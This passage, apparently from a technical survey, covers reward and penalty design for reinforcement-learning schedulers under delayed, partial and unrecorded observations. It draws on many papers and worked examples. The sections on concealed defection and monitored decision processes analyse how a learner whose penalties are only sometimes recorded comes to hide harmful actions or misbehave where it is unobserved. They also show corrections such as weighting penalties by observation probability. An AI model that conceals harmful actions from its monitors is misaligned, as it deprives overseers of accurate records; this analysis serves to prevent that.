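Omer and colleagues describe this as a chicken-and-egg problem, because the admitted rate depends on the policy and the best policy depends on the rate in the cost function. (The penalty for messages in Oralytics had the same circularity.) Omer and colleagues used the unadjusted arrival rate. Even the correct rate would not solve the larger problem. In the earlier example, it gives the right delay of 2.5 milliseconds, but the policy that loses a fifth of the packets still looks better.

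### Long waits behind a short average

An average also hides how the waiting is divided among packets. The total wait is 200 milliseconds if 100 packets wait 2 milliseconds each, or if 99 wait 1 millisecond and one waits 101. A penalty on queue length is the same in both cases, although the packet that waits 101 milliseconds may be useless by the time it arrives.

*Delay-Based Back-Pressure Scheduling in Multihop Wireless Networks* (2010) shows how badly this can go with a fixed rule. The rule passes packets along a chain of transmitters and favours links with a much longer queue at one end than at the other. In a simulation, one sender had ten packets and no more to send, while two others had a steady stream. The short queue never grew, so the rule kept serving the longer ones, and that sender's last few packets were still waiting after a million slots. A rule based on delays instead of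 queue lengths delivered them promptly. In a larger network, the two rules had similar average queues, and therefore similar average delays, but a user whose packets came in occasional bursts waited much longer under the queue-length rule.

Some recent schedulers use limited information about packet age without tracking every packet. *Multi-Agent Transformer for Queue-Level XR Traffic Scheduling in TSN Networks* (2026) bases its penalty on the age of the oldest waiting packet divided by its deadline, and counts only the worst queue. Each agent observes four numbers for its queue, including that age. A packet stuck at the front therefore raises the penalty even if the queue behind it is short.

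*Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Scheduling for Wi-Fi Multi-Access Point Coordination* (2025) also lets the policy observe how long the first packet in each queue has waited and adds a bonus when the scheduler sends the packet at the head of the line. The paper calls this reward shaping, but the bonus is never offset later, so the guarantee for potential-based shaping does not cover it.

In *A Constrained RL Approach for Cost-Efficient Delivery of Latency-Sensitive Applications* (2026), the learner that schedules packets observes only the total backlog on each path. It decides how many packets to send, hold or drop, and a hand-written rule chooses which ones by their remaining lifetimes. This keeps the learner's problem small, but the learner cannot distinguish a backlog of fresh packets from one of packets about to expire.

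Hard deadlines make it easier to track individual packets, because none stays in the buffer for long. *A Hybrid Reinforcement Learning Framework for Hard Latency Constrained Resource Scheduling* (2025) tracks them for users who receive at most one new packet per slot. It drops any packet that misses its deadline of $D$ slots, so it needs to record the remaining size of at most about $D$ packets per user.

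### Delay rewards in deep reinforcement learning

In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Load Balancing using Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Singh, Marouani and colleagues (2025) trained a learner to divide a company's traffic between a private link and the public internet. They found that delay alone was not a sufficient reward, because it stops rising once the queue is full and further congestion appears as lost packets.

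Their routers hold 100 packets, and the private link carries 6 megabits per second. If packets are 1,500 bytes long, a full queue takes 0.2 seconds to clear. If senders do not slow down, traffic 10% above the link's capacity fills the queue, and the router drops 9% of packets. At 50% above capacity, it drops 33%, but the packets that get through still wait about 0.2 seconds. The delay penalty is therefore almost the same in both cases and gives the learner little incentive to relieve the more congested link. Singh and colleagues used rewards based on packet loss or on how much of each user's demand the network met.

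Other recent systems add these terms to a delay penalty. The reward in *Hierarchical Multi-Timescale Deep Reinforcement Learning for QoS-Aware AI-RAN Configuration* (2026) is the share of waiting and newly arrived traffic that the network serves, minus separate penalties for exceeding limits on delay and unreliability. The weights differ between classes of traffic and follow the requirements in the 5G standard. These requirements are a reasonable guide to which class is more urgent, but they do not establish how many milliseconds of delay are as bad as one lost packet.

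*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Radio Resource Management* (2025) combines throughput with a heavier penalty for delays above 100 milliseconds. The separate delay term is essential because the paper trains for the long-run average reward instead of a discounted sum. As the discount factor approaches 1, a pure throughput reward penalizes a lost packet more heavily relative to a delayed one, without limit. Training on the long-run average of throughput alone would not reward a scheduler for sending a packet sooner, except when doing so makes room for others.

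### A reward that depends on an earlier link

In these schedulers a packet leaves the system in one transmission. *Delay Constrained Buffer-Aided Relay Selection in the Internet of Things* (Huang, Chen and Gong, 2020) studies a network in which every packet needs two transmissions. A source sends the packet to one of several relays, which stores it in a buffer and later sends it to the destination. Only one link can be active in each slot. The learner receives a reward when a packet reaches the destination within a target delay, and it never receives one for choosing a link from the source to a relay.

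The first choice can nevertheless determine whether a packet can earn the reward. Suppose the target is six slots and each relay sends its packets in the order they came. A packet sent to an empty relay can arrive in two slots. A packet sent to a relay with five packets waiting needs one slot to reach the relay and six more for the relay to send those five and then the packet itself, so it will be late whatever the learner does next. Both choices earn zero immediately, so a myopic learner has no reason to prefer the empty relay. Huang and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.9, which lets the later reward for a timely delivery count towards the value of choosing a relay.

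The learner observes the length of each relay's queue and which links are usable, but not how long the packets have waited. It finds out a packet's delay only when the packet arrives. With ten relays, each with a buffer for ten packets, there are about $2.7 \times 10^{16}$ states even if waiting times are left out.

Many actions are also impossible at any given moment because a link is too weak or a relay's buffer is full or empty. Huang and colleagues tried penalizing the learner for choosing an impossible link. This should not change the best policy, since the learner can always send nothing without a penalty. With the penalty, the learner quickly learns to avoid impossible links, but they argue that it can also come to treat any unpenalized action as good enough and settle on a poor policy. In their simulations, more packets arrived in time when they dropped the penalty and instead trained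 the learner to give every impossible action a value of zero.

The best version delivered nearly 0.5 packets per slot within a target of six slots. No policy can exceed 0.5, because each packet takes two transmissions. In a test with relays at different distances, a rule that always uses the strongest link delivered only about 0.3, even with a target of 100 slots.

The reward can also arrive after the learner has taken further actions. *Delay-Aware Reinforcement Learning for O-RAN Control under Stochastic Reward Feedback* (2026) studies a mobile network in which this lag is random. An ordinary learner may then credit the wrong action. With a correction for the lag, three standard algorithms all lost fewer packets and broke their delay limits less often. For the most urgent traffic, only the corrected versions kept delays below a millisecond more than 99.9% of the time. The correction matches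 each reward to the right action, but it cannot add a cost that the reward leaves out.

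## When the policy cannot see what the penalty depends on

In Huang and colleagues' relay network, the learner loses its reward whenever a packet is late, but when it chooses a link, it cannot observe how long packets have been waiting.

### The expected penalty

A policy cannot distinguish between hidden states that fit the same history $h$ of observations and actions. If it takes action $a$, the penalty $c(s,a)$ depends on the actual state $s$. Over many runs with the same history, the penalty averages

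$$\bar c(h,a) = \sum_s P(s \mid h)\, c(s,a)$$

where $P(s \mid h)$ is the belief. Agarwal and Aggarwal prove this for policies that receive the state late, but it holds for any hidden state. Designers therefore don't need to adjust the penalty for what the policy cannot see. The penalties vary more than the policy can explain, but their average is right. With enough data, training can find the best policy among those with the same information.

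For example, suppose a base station can send a packet over its main link for free or over a backup link at a charge of 4. The main link is congested 30% of the time, and a packet sent over it then arrives late and incurs a penalty of 10. The expected penalty on the main link is 3, which is less than 4, so a policy that cannot observe the congestion should always use the main link. The backup link would have been better for 30% of the packets, but no policy with the same information has a lower average cost. A policy that could observe the congestion would use the backup link only when the main link was congested, which would reduce the average cost to 1.2. No amount of training on the original observations can recover the difference of 1.8.

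The first policy depends only on the average penalty, so the designers could apply a fixed penalty of 3 to every packet on the main link and get the same behaviour. That fixed penalty would become wrong if they later installed a congestion sensor. The policy would still be comparing 3 with 4, so it would use the main link even when it observed congestion. Designers who give a policy new observations should therefore check the penalty again, even if it worked well before.

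### Why memory matters

Some of the missing information may be in the past. For example, a transmitter might serve two users, A and B, and observe nothing. One packet is always waiting, and whenever the transmitter delivers it, a packet for the other user replaces it. In each slot the transmitter picks a user, and it incurs a penalty of 1 if the waiting packet is for the other user.

A memoryless policy that always picks A delivers at most one packet, then gets stuck on a packet for B and incurs a penalty of 1 in every slot. Picking A with probability $p$ avoids getting stuck, because a packet for A then waits $1/p$ slots on average and a packet for B waits $1/(1-p)$. The transmitter therefore delivers $2p(1-p)$ packets per slot. The best choice is $p = 1/2$, which lowers the average penalty to 0.5.

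A transmitter that remembers its last choice can do much better by alternating between the users. After at most one mistake at the start, it picks the right user in every slot. In general, a policy that can use its whole history gains nothing from randomising, unless it also has to respect a limit on cost.

Finding the best action for every possible history or belief takes a lot of computation, so Agarwal and Aggarwal propose an algorithm that instead learns what each action would be worth to a policy that sees the state, averages these values over the belief, and picks the action with the highest average. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $|A|$ actions, they prove that this loses at most $(1-1/|A|)/(1-\gamma)^2$ compared with seeing everything. For two actions and a discount factor of 0.9, this bound is 50, which is five times the largest possible return and so guarantees nothing. The algorithm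 still did better than three earlier methods at balancing a pole on a cart with delayed observations.

The shortcut can fail badly when the policy has to act in order to learn anything, because its values assume that the state will be visible from the next step on. Dutta and colleagues' channel clears with probability 0.2 if blocked and stays clear with probability 0.9. Suppose its transmitter has a single packet. Sending costs 5, waiting costs 1 per slot, and there is no discounting. A transmitter that sees the channel has an expected cost of 5 when it is clear and 10 when it is blocked. One that can't see the channel believes, after a long time without sending, that it is clear with probability two thirds. At that belief, the shortcut estimates a cost of 8.33 for sending and 7.67 for holding the packet, so the transmitter holds. It also holds at every lower belief. After one failed attempt,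 it would never send again, because it would always expect to see the channel in the next slot. Retrying in every slot would deliver the packet after five attempts on average.

### Acting on old observations

A policy may also observe the right quantity too late. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) treats such delayed observations as a form of partial observability. This form is easier to handle than most because the policy has access to the actions it has taken since the observation.

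Suppose a scheduler last saw the queue three slots ago, when it held eight packets. In the three slots since, the scheduler has sent two, zero and three packets, and a new packet arrived in each slot with probability 0.5. The queue now holds 3, 4, 5 or 6 packets, with probabilities 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. If the penalty equals the queue length, its expected value is 4.5. If the penalty applied only to queues of more than five packets, the scheduler would need the full distribution, because the 1/8 chance of a penalty can't be worked out from the average alone.

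The scheduler can compute all this from the last queue length it saw and its actions since then. With a constant delay of $\Delta$ steps, the enlarged state is

$$x_t = (s_{t-\Delta},\, a_{t-\Delta},\, \dots,\, a_{t-1})$$

as *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) defines it. Older observations add nothing if the original process has no memory beyond its present state. In terms of $x_t$ the problem is fully observed again, so the Bellman equation applies, and the best policy for the enlarged problem is also the best one for the delayed problem.

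The number of enlarged states grows quickly with the delay. With 11 possible queue lengths and five actions, a delay of three slots gives 1,375 states, and a delay of ten gives about 107 million. Chen, Bai and colleagues (2023) prove in *Efficient RL with Impaired Observability* that a learner does not have to try them all. It only has to estimate the one-step transitions of the original problem, because the enlarged problem is built from them. Their regret bound grows with the square root of the number of original states and actions, though computing the policy can still take exponentially long.

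This regret compares the learner with the best policy that has the same delayed observations. Chen and colleagues also compare that policy with one that sees everything. If the transitions are deterministic, there is no gap, since the policy can work out the present state exactly. In one of their examples, the only reward comes at step $d+1$, for an action that matches a state that has not changed since the start. With a delay of $d$ steps, the first observation arrives just in time and the policy loses no reward. With a delay of $d+1$, the policy has to guess between two actions and loses about half of it. Liotet proves that, in general, a longer delay cannot raise the best attainable return, but the example shows that a single extra step of delay can cause the whole loss.

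In practice, much of the damage from delay comes from the learning algorithm. *Addressing Signal Delay in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested standard algorithms on simulated walking robots. A one-step delay reduced the algorithms' scores considerably, and delays of more than four steps were catastrophic, even for a method with a memory of past observations. But *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (Wikman, Proutiere and Broman, 2025) points out that the transitions in these simulations are deterministic. In theory, then, the delay should not matter.

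Wang and colleagues recovered most of the lost performance by giving the policy its recent actions and changing how they trained it. Their algorithms train an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how good those actions are. Only the actor has to work in real time. The critic learns from recorded runs after the late observations have arrived, so it can use the true state at every step. Their best versions scored about as well with large delays as standard algorithms did without any. A transmitter's designers could do the same in a simulator, where the critic can observe the channel even though the actor cannot. However, earlier research found that giving the actor and critic different information can bias training.

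### When the lag is random or unknown

When the lag is random, the scheduler may not know which observation will arrive next, or when. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays*, propose a simple solution for cases where the maximum lag is known. The policy holds back each observation until its age reaches that maximum. The lag is then constant, and the enlarged state works as before. In their tests, this performed almost exactly like the same algorithm under a constant delay of that length.

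This is also the method's weakness, because if observations usually arrive after two steps but occasionally take twenty, the policy always acts on information that is twenty steps old. Wikman and colleagues consider this too cautious. In their system, a policy controls a machine over a network, and the delay before its commands arrive is unknown when it sends them. The policy therefore sends a table of actions instead of a single one, with a row for each possible delay. When a table arrives, the machine picks the row that matches the delay and works through its actions until a newer table arrives.

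Wikman and colleagues added noise to the simulated robots' actions so that delay would matter, and compared their method with others that always assume the worst lag. Their method scored best in 14 of 15 combinations of robot and delay pattern. For a walking humanoid with one of the patterns, it scored 4,609, while the best of the other methods scored 585. To fill in the table, the policy has to estimate which of its earlier commands will have taken effect, which it does by assuming that they all have the same lag. The estimate is good when lags change slowly and poor during a sudden spike.

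Late observations cause a further difficulty when they arrive out of order and each shows only part of the state. Suppose a scheduler receives a report of how many packets arrived in each slot but never sees the queue itself. If the report for slot 5 comes before the report for slot 4, the scheduler still needs both, because the queue depends on both. Karamzade, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays*, therefore keep recent observations in a buffer. When a late observation arrives, their method goes back to the step it belongs to and recomputes the belief about the state from there. An exact belief is all a policy needs to act as well as its information allows, but their method uses a learned model and only approximates that belief.

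### A limit on cost and a window of recent history

So far the penalty has had a fixed weight. If the designers limit the cost instead, limited memory can also make a policy exceed the limit. In *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026) study a learner that has to keep its expected discounted cost below a limit without seeing the state. The learner treats a window of the last $l$ actions and $l+1$ observations as the state. A Lagrange multiplier sets the weight on cost during training.

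Ignoring everything before the window does little harm if old information soon stops mattering. Zaccaria and colleagues make this precise with an assumption called filter stability. Under this assumption, adding the same action and observation to two histories that lead to different beliefs shrinks the distance between those beliefs to at most $1-\kappa$ times what it was, for some $\kappa$ between 0 and 1.

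The channel in Dutta and colleagues' simulations meets this condition. A silent slot changes the belief $b$ to $0.2 + 0.7b$, which shrinks any difference between two beliefs to 70% of its size, and an attempt to send removes the difference, so $\kappa$ is 0.3. A hidden state that never changes can violate the condition. If a user's only complaint about delay came a year ago, a short window no longer contains it, although the user may still be just as sensitive to delay.

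For rewards and costs between 0 and 1 per step, Zaccaria and colleagues prove that a policy's return in the window model differs from its real return by at most

$$\delta(l) = \frac{2(1-\kappa)^l}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

and the same bound holds for its total cost. With $\kappa = 0.5$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and a window of 8, the error is at most $2 \times 0.0039 \times 100 = 0.78$, compared with a maximum return of 10. Longer windows reduce the error quickly, but the number of possible windows grows even faster. These are the figures for a problem with five observations and four actions:

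| Window length | Largest error | Possible windows |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.5 | 800,000 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 128 billion |
| 10 | 0.20 | 51 trillion |

A window of 4 gives no guarantee because the error bound exceeds the maximum return. For the transmitter's channel, with $\kappa = 0.3$, a window of 8 isn't enough either, and reducing the bound to 0.66 takes a window of 16.

Zaccaria and colleagues tested the method on a grid of 7 by 7 cells. The learner has to reach a goal while avoiding unsafe cells, but instead of its position it sees only one of five labels, such as "edge" or "near-hazard", and one label in ten is random. It earns 1 for every step at the goal and incurs a cost of 1 for every step in an unsafe cell. The limit on the discounted cost is 0.692. For comparison, they computed three reference policies with planning methods that know how the grid works and do not forget anything:

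| Reference policy | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Position hidden, cost limited | 3.426 | 0.684 |
| Position hidden, no limit | 3.898 | 1.302 |
| Position visible, cost limited | 4.162 | 0.692 |

Hiding the position reduces the reward by 18% at almost the same cost, which is roughly equivalent to reaching the goal after ten steps instead of eight. The policy that cannot observe its position tends to keep to the edge of the grid, while the one that can goes through the middle. Observing the position helps more here than lifting the limit, since the third policy gets more reward than the second at about half the cost.

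The bound also explains why designers have to tighten the limit. A policy that exactly meets the limit in the window model may exceed it by up to $\delta(l)$ in reality, so ruling this out requires training with a limit of $0.692 - \delta(l)$. If $\kappa$ were 0.5, a window of 8 would require a limit below zero, which no policy can meet. A window of 10 would allow a limit of about 0.50.

The main experiments did not tighten the limit, because $\kappa$ was unknown, and the learned policies exceeded it. Policies with no memory earned an average reward of 1.599 at a cost of 1.374. A window of 4 roughly doubled the reward to 3.329 and reduced the cost to 0.929, which was still a third above the limit. Some of the excess may come from unfinished training. In a separate test with a window of 3, Zaccaria and colleagues lowered the training limit in steps to 0.336, which reduced both the real cost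 and the reward. Their guarantee covers only the average over all the policies that training produces, so the last policy may be worse.

### A robot arm that cannot see the obstacles

Designers can sometimes build caution into the penalty instead. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach a goal past two pillars. The policy observes the position and velocity of the arm's tip and the position of the goal, but nothing about the pillars. The pillars stand in the same places in every episode, apart from a random drift of up to 15 mm, so the policy can learn roughly where they are. Their radius is always 30 mm in training.

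The basic reward includes a penalty of 0.2 for every step the tip spends inside a pillar, which the simulation allows it to pass through. Hao added a second penalty for coming within 80 mm of a pillar's surface. It rises in proportion to the square of the tip's depth into this zone, from 0 at 80 mm to 1.5 at the surface. This second penalty is not potential-based, and Hao intends it to change the best policy.

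Policies trained with the proximity penalty kept a minimum clearance of 47.9 mm on average, against 9.6 mm without it. At the training radius, both groups reached the goal without a collision more than 90% of the time, and the difference between them was not significant. Hao then tested the same policies with thicker pillars:

| Pillar radius | Safe success with proximity penalty | Without it |
|---|---|---|
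| 30 mm (as in training) | 94.3% | 92.5% |
| 40 mm | 94.3% | 32.9% |
| 55 mm | 89.4% | 9.5% |

The safer paths were about 19% longer.

The path of Hao's policy depends only on the goal, so it passes about 78 mm from a pillar's centre whatever the pillar's radius. Its clearance falls from 48 mm when the radius is 30 mm to 23 mm when it is 55 mm. The policy has no memory, but adding memory would not help, because the pillars do not affect anything the policy observes, even when the tip passes through one. A conventional planner that reads the pillars' positions and size kept about 49 mm of clearance at every radius, but its paths were more than twice as long.

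Hao also trained ten policies with the collision penalty raised to 25 times its original size and ten with it raised to 50 times, all without the proximity penalty. Only one of the first ten and two of the second were still safe at least half the time with the thickest pillars, compared with all 30 policies trained with the proximity penalty. The collision penalty is zero everywhere outside a pillar, so a path that misses by 5 mm is penalized no more than one that misses by 50 mm, and it is shorter. The drift gives the policy some reason to stay further away, since a very close path will sometimes hit. This may be why the largest penalty raised the average clearance to 17.3 mm, slightly more than the drift. Even larger penalties might work, but Hao did not test them.

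The lack of observations was not the main problem either. When Hao let the policies see the pillars, those trained without the proximity penalty still collided in 83% of episodes at the largest radius, not significantly different from the 90% when the pillars were hidden. Hao suggests that with such a small collision penalty, a detour may not have been worth the extra steps even for a policy that saw the pillar in its way.

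The designers could also vary the radius during training. If the six tested radii, from 30 to 55 mm in steps of 5, were equally likely, a path 42 mm from a pillar's centre would hit three of the six sizes, and one at 52 mm would hit only the largest. The expected collision penalty would fall as the path moved away from the pillar, so even a policy that cannot see the radius could learn to keep its distance. Hao left this out because the experiment was meant to test sizes absent from training.

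## When part of the cost is missing from the training signal

The policy controlling Hao's robot arm could not observe the pillars, but training penalized it for every step the arm spent inside one. If the simulator had missed some of those collisions, the average penalty would have been too low, even if the policy had been able to observe the pillars.

If an action has a cost $c$ and the training signal includes that cost with probability $p$, the average penalty is $p \times c$. When $p$ is the same for every cost, the omission only scales the penalty down. In the two-action example with a discount factor of 0.9, the right penalty for defecting is 0.9. If the training signal includes the cost of only half of all defections, the average penalty is 0.45, which is less than the immediate gain of 0.5, so a myopic learner defects.

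Designers who know the observation probability can divide each recorded penalty by it, which statisticians call inverse probability weighting. Let $Z$ be 1 if training records the cost and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{Z\,c}{p}\right] = p \cdot \frac{c}{p} = c$$

The return is a sum, so correcting the average penalty at every step also corrects the expected return of every policy, and the best policy is again the right one. But the training signal becomes noisier, because most penalties are still missing and the rest are now large. The variance of the corrected penalty is $c^2(1-p)/p$. For a penalty of 0.9 this gives:

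| Observation probability | Penalty when recorded | Standard deviation | Defections needed to estimate the average to within about 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 0.9 | 81 |
| 20% | 4.5 | 1.8 | 324 |
| 1% | 90 | 8.95 | 8,019 |

(The last column gives the number at which the standard error is 0.1.)

Designers who tune the penalty weight by trial and error might reach the same correction without noticing that records are missing. The correction works only while every cost is equally likely to go unrecorded.

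### Concealed defection

Suppose the learner in the two-action example has a third option, a concealed defection. It has the same effects as an open one, but concealing it costs 0.1, and training records it only 20% of the time. Training records every open defection. These are the scores of the three actions compared with cooperating:

| | Cooperate | Defect openly | Defect in secret |
|---|---|---|---|
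| No penalty, myopic learner | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Penalty of 0.9 when recorded | 0 | −0.40 | 0.22 |
| Penalty divided by observation probability | 0 | −0.40 | −0.50 |
| True worth | 0 | −0.40 | −0.50 |

Without a penalty, a myopic learner defects openly, which has a true value of −0.40. With the penalty, concealed defection scores 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.22 and becomes the best action in training. Its true value is −0.50, so the penalty has made the outcome worse. The harm to the next round is the same, and the learner also loses 0.1 by concealing the defection.

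Dividing each recorded penalty by its observation probability corrects the learner's choice. The learner now receives a penalty of 0.9 for a recorded open defection and 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5 for a recorded concealed one. The average penalty is 0.9 for both kinds of defection, so the learner cooperates.

A single larger penalty is a poor substitute for the weighted penalties. At any penalty between 0.125 and 2, the learner conceals its defection. Above 2 it cooperates, but only while the gain from defecting stays at 0.5. Suppose the gain is 1.2 in some rounds, so that the true value of open defection is 0.3 and that of concealed defection is 0.2. With a penalty of 2.1, open defection scores −0.9 and concealed defection scores 0.68. The learner still conceals its defection, although defecting openly would be better for everyone concerned. With the weighted penalties, it defects openly in these rounds.

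The correction still works if the estimated probability is somewhat wrong. If the designers believe that 40% of concealed defections are recorded in training, they set the penalty at 2.25, which averages 0.45 and is just enough to deter them. If they believe the figure is 50%, the average falls to 0.36 and the learner conceals again.

The designers cannot estimate the probability that training records a harm from the penalties alone. If a concealed defection always does harm and training records a fifth of those harms, the records look the same as if it did harm a fifth of the time and training recorded every case. The defection's true worth is −0.50 in the first situation and 0.22 in the second. To tell them apart, the designers need another source of information, such as a full inspection of a random sample of rounds.

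### Unrecorded shaping terms

Potential-based shaping survives one kind of omission without any correction. If training records every shaping term with the same probability $p$, the average extra reward is

$$p\,\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big]$$

This is ordinary shaping with the potential $p\,\Phi$. The terms still cancel on average, though not in every run, and the best policy stays the same. Designers don't need to know $p$.

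The cancellation fails if training systematically leaves out one part of a loop. Suppose a packet can pass back and forth between a far router with potential 0 and a near router with potential 10. Delivering it from the near router gives a reward of 20 and ends the episode in a state with potential 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, moving to the near router adds a reward of 9 and moving back adds a penalty of 10. The penalty comes one step later, so it is discounted to 9 and the round trip adds zero in total.

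If training never records the move back, each round trip earns 9. Starting from the far router, the two possible policies have these returns:

| | All terms recorded | Each term recorded half the time | Move back never recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver the packet | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Pass it back and forth forever | 0 | 0 | 47.4 |

In the last column, the policy that scores best in training never delivers the packet. The remaining terms reward progress but don't take the reward back when that progress is undone, and the same kind of bonus taught the bicycle-riding agent to ride in circles.

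Omitting only part of a term can also change the best policy. If training records all the other terms, delivering remains the best policy as long as training records at least 62% of the moves back. Below that, the designers have to divide the term for moving back by its observation probability, as they did with the penalty for concealed defection.

### Monitored decision processes

In these examples, the observation probability depends only on the current action. It can also depend on what the learner did earlier, such as whether it switched on a sensor. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) models this with the framework introduced earlier, in which a separate monitor determines when the learner sees the reward. Like the environment, the monitor has its own states, actions and rewards. A monitor state might be whether the homeowner is in, and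 a monitor action might be to ask for feedback, which carries a small negative reward.

At each step the learner observes the monitor's reward $r^m_t$ and either the environment's reward $r^e_t$ or a symbol meaning "nothing observed". The objective counts both rewards in full:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1}\,\big(r^e_t + r^m_t\big)$$

Because the environment's reward does not depend on the monitor, a household robot that loses reward for spilling water when the owner is home can conclude that it also does when the owner is out. Parisi and colleagues considered treating the wet floor as a delayed penalty that arrives when the owner returns. But the floor may dry before then, or the robot may learn to spill water only where the owner won't look.

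The learner still needs some number in place of an unseen reward. Using zero for an unseen cost assumes the best possible value. Parisi and colleagues illustrate this with three places in a row, A, B and C. Going from B to A and back gives rewards of −10 on one move and +2 on the other, while going from B to C and back gives −1 and +1. The learner can ask to see any reward without penalty. If it counts unseen rewards as zero, it can ask only on the move worth +2, so the trip to A appears to earn 2 when it really loses 8. The learner therefore prefers it to the trip to C, which loses nothing overall.

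(A monitor that alters rewards can cause a similar error. Designers often clip rewards to between −1 and 1 to stabilise training. After clipping, both trips appear to be worth zero.)

The paper tested several treatments on a three-by-three grid. Reaching the goal earns 1, some cells carry a penalty of 10, and asking to see a reward carries a penalty of 0.2. The best policy avoids the penalized cells and never asks.

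| Treatment of an unseen reward | Policy after training |
|---|---|
| Count it as 0 | Crosses costly cells without asking, then asks at the goal |
| Count it as −10 | Always asks |
| Count it as 1 | Never asks and never goes to the goal |
| Skip the update | Always asks |
| Use the average reward seen for the same move | Best policy |

Counting unseen rewards as zero causes two opposite mistakes here. The learner avoids observing rewards where they are negative, and it accepts a penalty to observe the reward at the goal because a reward of 1 would count as zero if unseen. If the learner instead skips the update whenever the reward is unseen, it never learns what happens when it does not ask to see the reward.

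The last method, which Parisi and colleagues call a reward model, does not need the observation probability, because missing rewards are marked as missing and the learner can average the others. This average is correct only if the chance of seeing a reward does not depend on its size. Suppose half of a link's packets take 2 milliseconds and half take 20, and the system records every short delay but only half of the long ones. The recorded delays then average 8 milliseconds, while the true average is 11. Counting each recorded long delay twice corrects the error, and this is again division by the observation probability.

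Parisi and colleagues prove that a learner with a reward model converges to the best policy in a finite problem if it can keep returning to every situation, if there is some way to see each reward, and if the monitor shows either the true reward or nothing. In the grid with costly cells, the learner needed 445 steps on average, compared with 353 for one that saw every reward. Adding random noise to the rewards raised these figures to 9,793 and 5,686. In a harder version with five monitors, only one of which works at any moment, the learner needed 56,346 steps, compared with 23,087.

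### Costs that are never recorded

If the observation probability is zero, neither averaging nor weighting helps, because there are no observations to average and weighting would require dividing by zero. Suppose nobody records any harm from a concealed defection, either as a penalty or as a lower reward in the next round. Concealed defection is worth −0.5 if it does harm and 0.4 if it doesn't.

Both worlds produce the same records, so any learner ends up choosing concealed defection with the same probability $x$ in both. If it cooperates the rest of the time, it loses $0.5x$ per round in the harmful world and $0.4(1-x)$ in the harmless one, compared with the best policy for each. No value of $x$ makes both losses zero. The larger loss is smallest at $x = 4/9$, where the learner loses about 0.22 per round in either world. A learner that always cooperates is optimal in the harmful world only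 because its fixed choice happens to suit that world.

Parisi and colleagues turn this argument into a definition. Two problems are indistinguishable if every policy produces each possible record with the same probability in both. A problem is solvable if at least one policy is optimal in every problem indistinguishable from it.

Under this definition, a problem can be solvable even if a cost is never recorded. If designers know that concealed defection does at most 0.3 of harm, it is worth at least 0.1 and is the best action whatever the actual harm is. The uncertainty matters only when it could change which action is best. This can easily happen with discarded packets, which return no time stamp, because the unrecorded loss from their delays might be anything from trivial to worse than the longest wait.

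Hopeless problems are at the other extreme. In these, the monitor never shows any of the environment's rewards, so the learner can learn nothing about them. Many unsolvable problems are not hopeless. In a grid with one cell whose reward is never visible, the learner may be unable to find out whether to cross that cell, but it can still learn to reach a visible reward elsewhere by a route that avoids it.

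For such problems, Parisi and colleagues propose the minimax objective, which makes precise the earlier idea of doing best under the worst assumption:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \min_{m' \in [m]} \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1} r_t \;\Big|\; \pi, m'\Big]$$

Here $[m]$ is the set of problems indistinguishable from the true problem $m$, and $r_t$ is the sum of the two rewards. In practice, the learner can assume the lowest possible value for every reward it can never observe and then solve the problem as usual.

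When the learner can conceal defection, the minimax-optimal choice is to cooperate. If the harm does not exist, the learner gives up 0.4 per round by cooperating, which is more than the 0.22 it would lose with the compromise. Minimax optimality protects the learner from the worst outcome, but it can make the learner miss a large gain. The choice also depends on the range of rewards the designers consider possible. If they set the maximum harm at 0.3, the same rule selects concealed defection.

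### Exploring to see rewards

The guarantee for the reward model requires the learner to see each reward often enough. Many algorithms explore optimistically, which means they assume an untried action is very good, try it, and lower the estimate if the reward is lower than expected. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) shows how this fails when seeing a reward has a cost. In the paper's example, the learner starts in a corridor with a small coin nearby and a large one at the far end. As in the grid described earlier, it can see rewards only after pushing a costly button.

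An optimistic learner starts with the same high estimate for both coins. It takes the nearer one without pushing the button and doesn't observe the reward, so its estimate stays high. It does the same in every later episode, never pushing the button, because its estimates for both coins are already as high as they can be.

Their algorithm ignores rewards when it explores. It counts how often it has tried each action in each state and picks the least-tried combination as a goal. At step $t$ it heads for that goal if

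$$\frac{\log t}{N} > \bar\beta$$

where $N$ is the number of times it has tried the goal combination and $\bar\beta$ is a threshold. Otherwise it takes the action it currently thinks best. With the threshold of 0.01 used in the experiments, it keeps exploring at step 10,000 until it has tried everything about 921 times. At step 1,000,000 the number is only about 1,382, so exploration takes up a shrinking share of the time. To reach its goals, the learner trains separate policies on a reward of 1 for arriving, which it can always observe.

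The researchers compared this method with five others in eight small environments with several kinds of monitor, running each combination 100 times. It was the only method that found the best policy in the vast majority of runs across all environments and monitors. Optimism did very well when the environment was deterministic and every reward was visible, but failed even under a monitor that randomly hid non-zero rewards half the time. In River Swim, where a current pushes the learner away from the larger reward, the new method did no worse than the others, but it wasn't significantly better.

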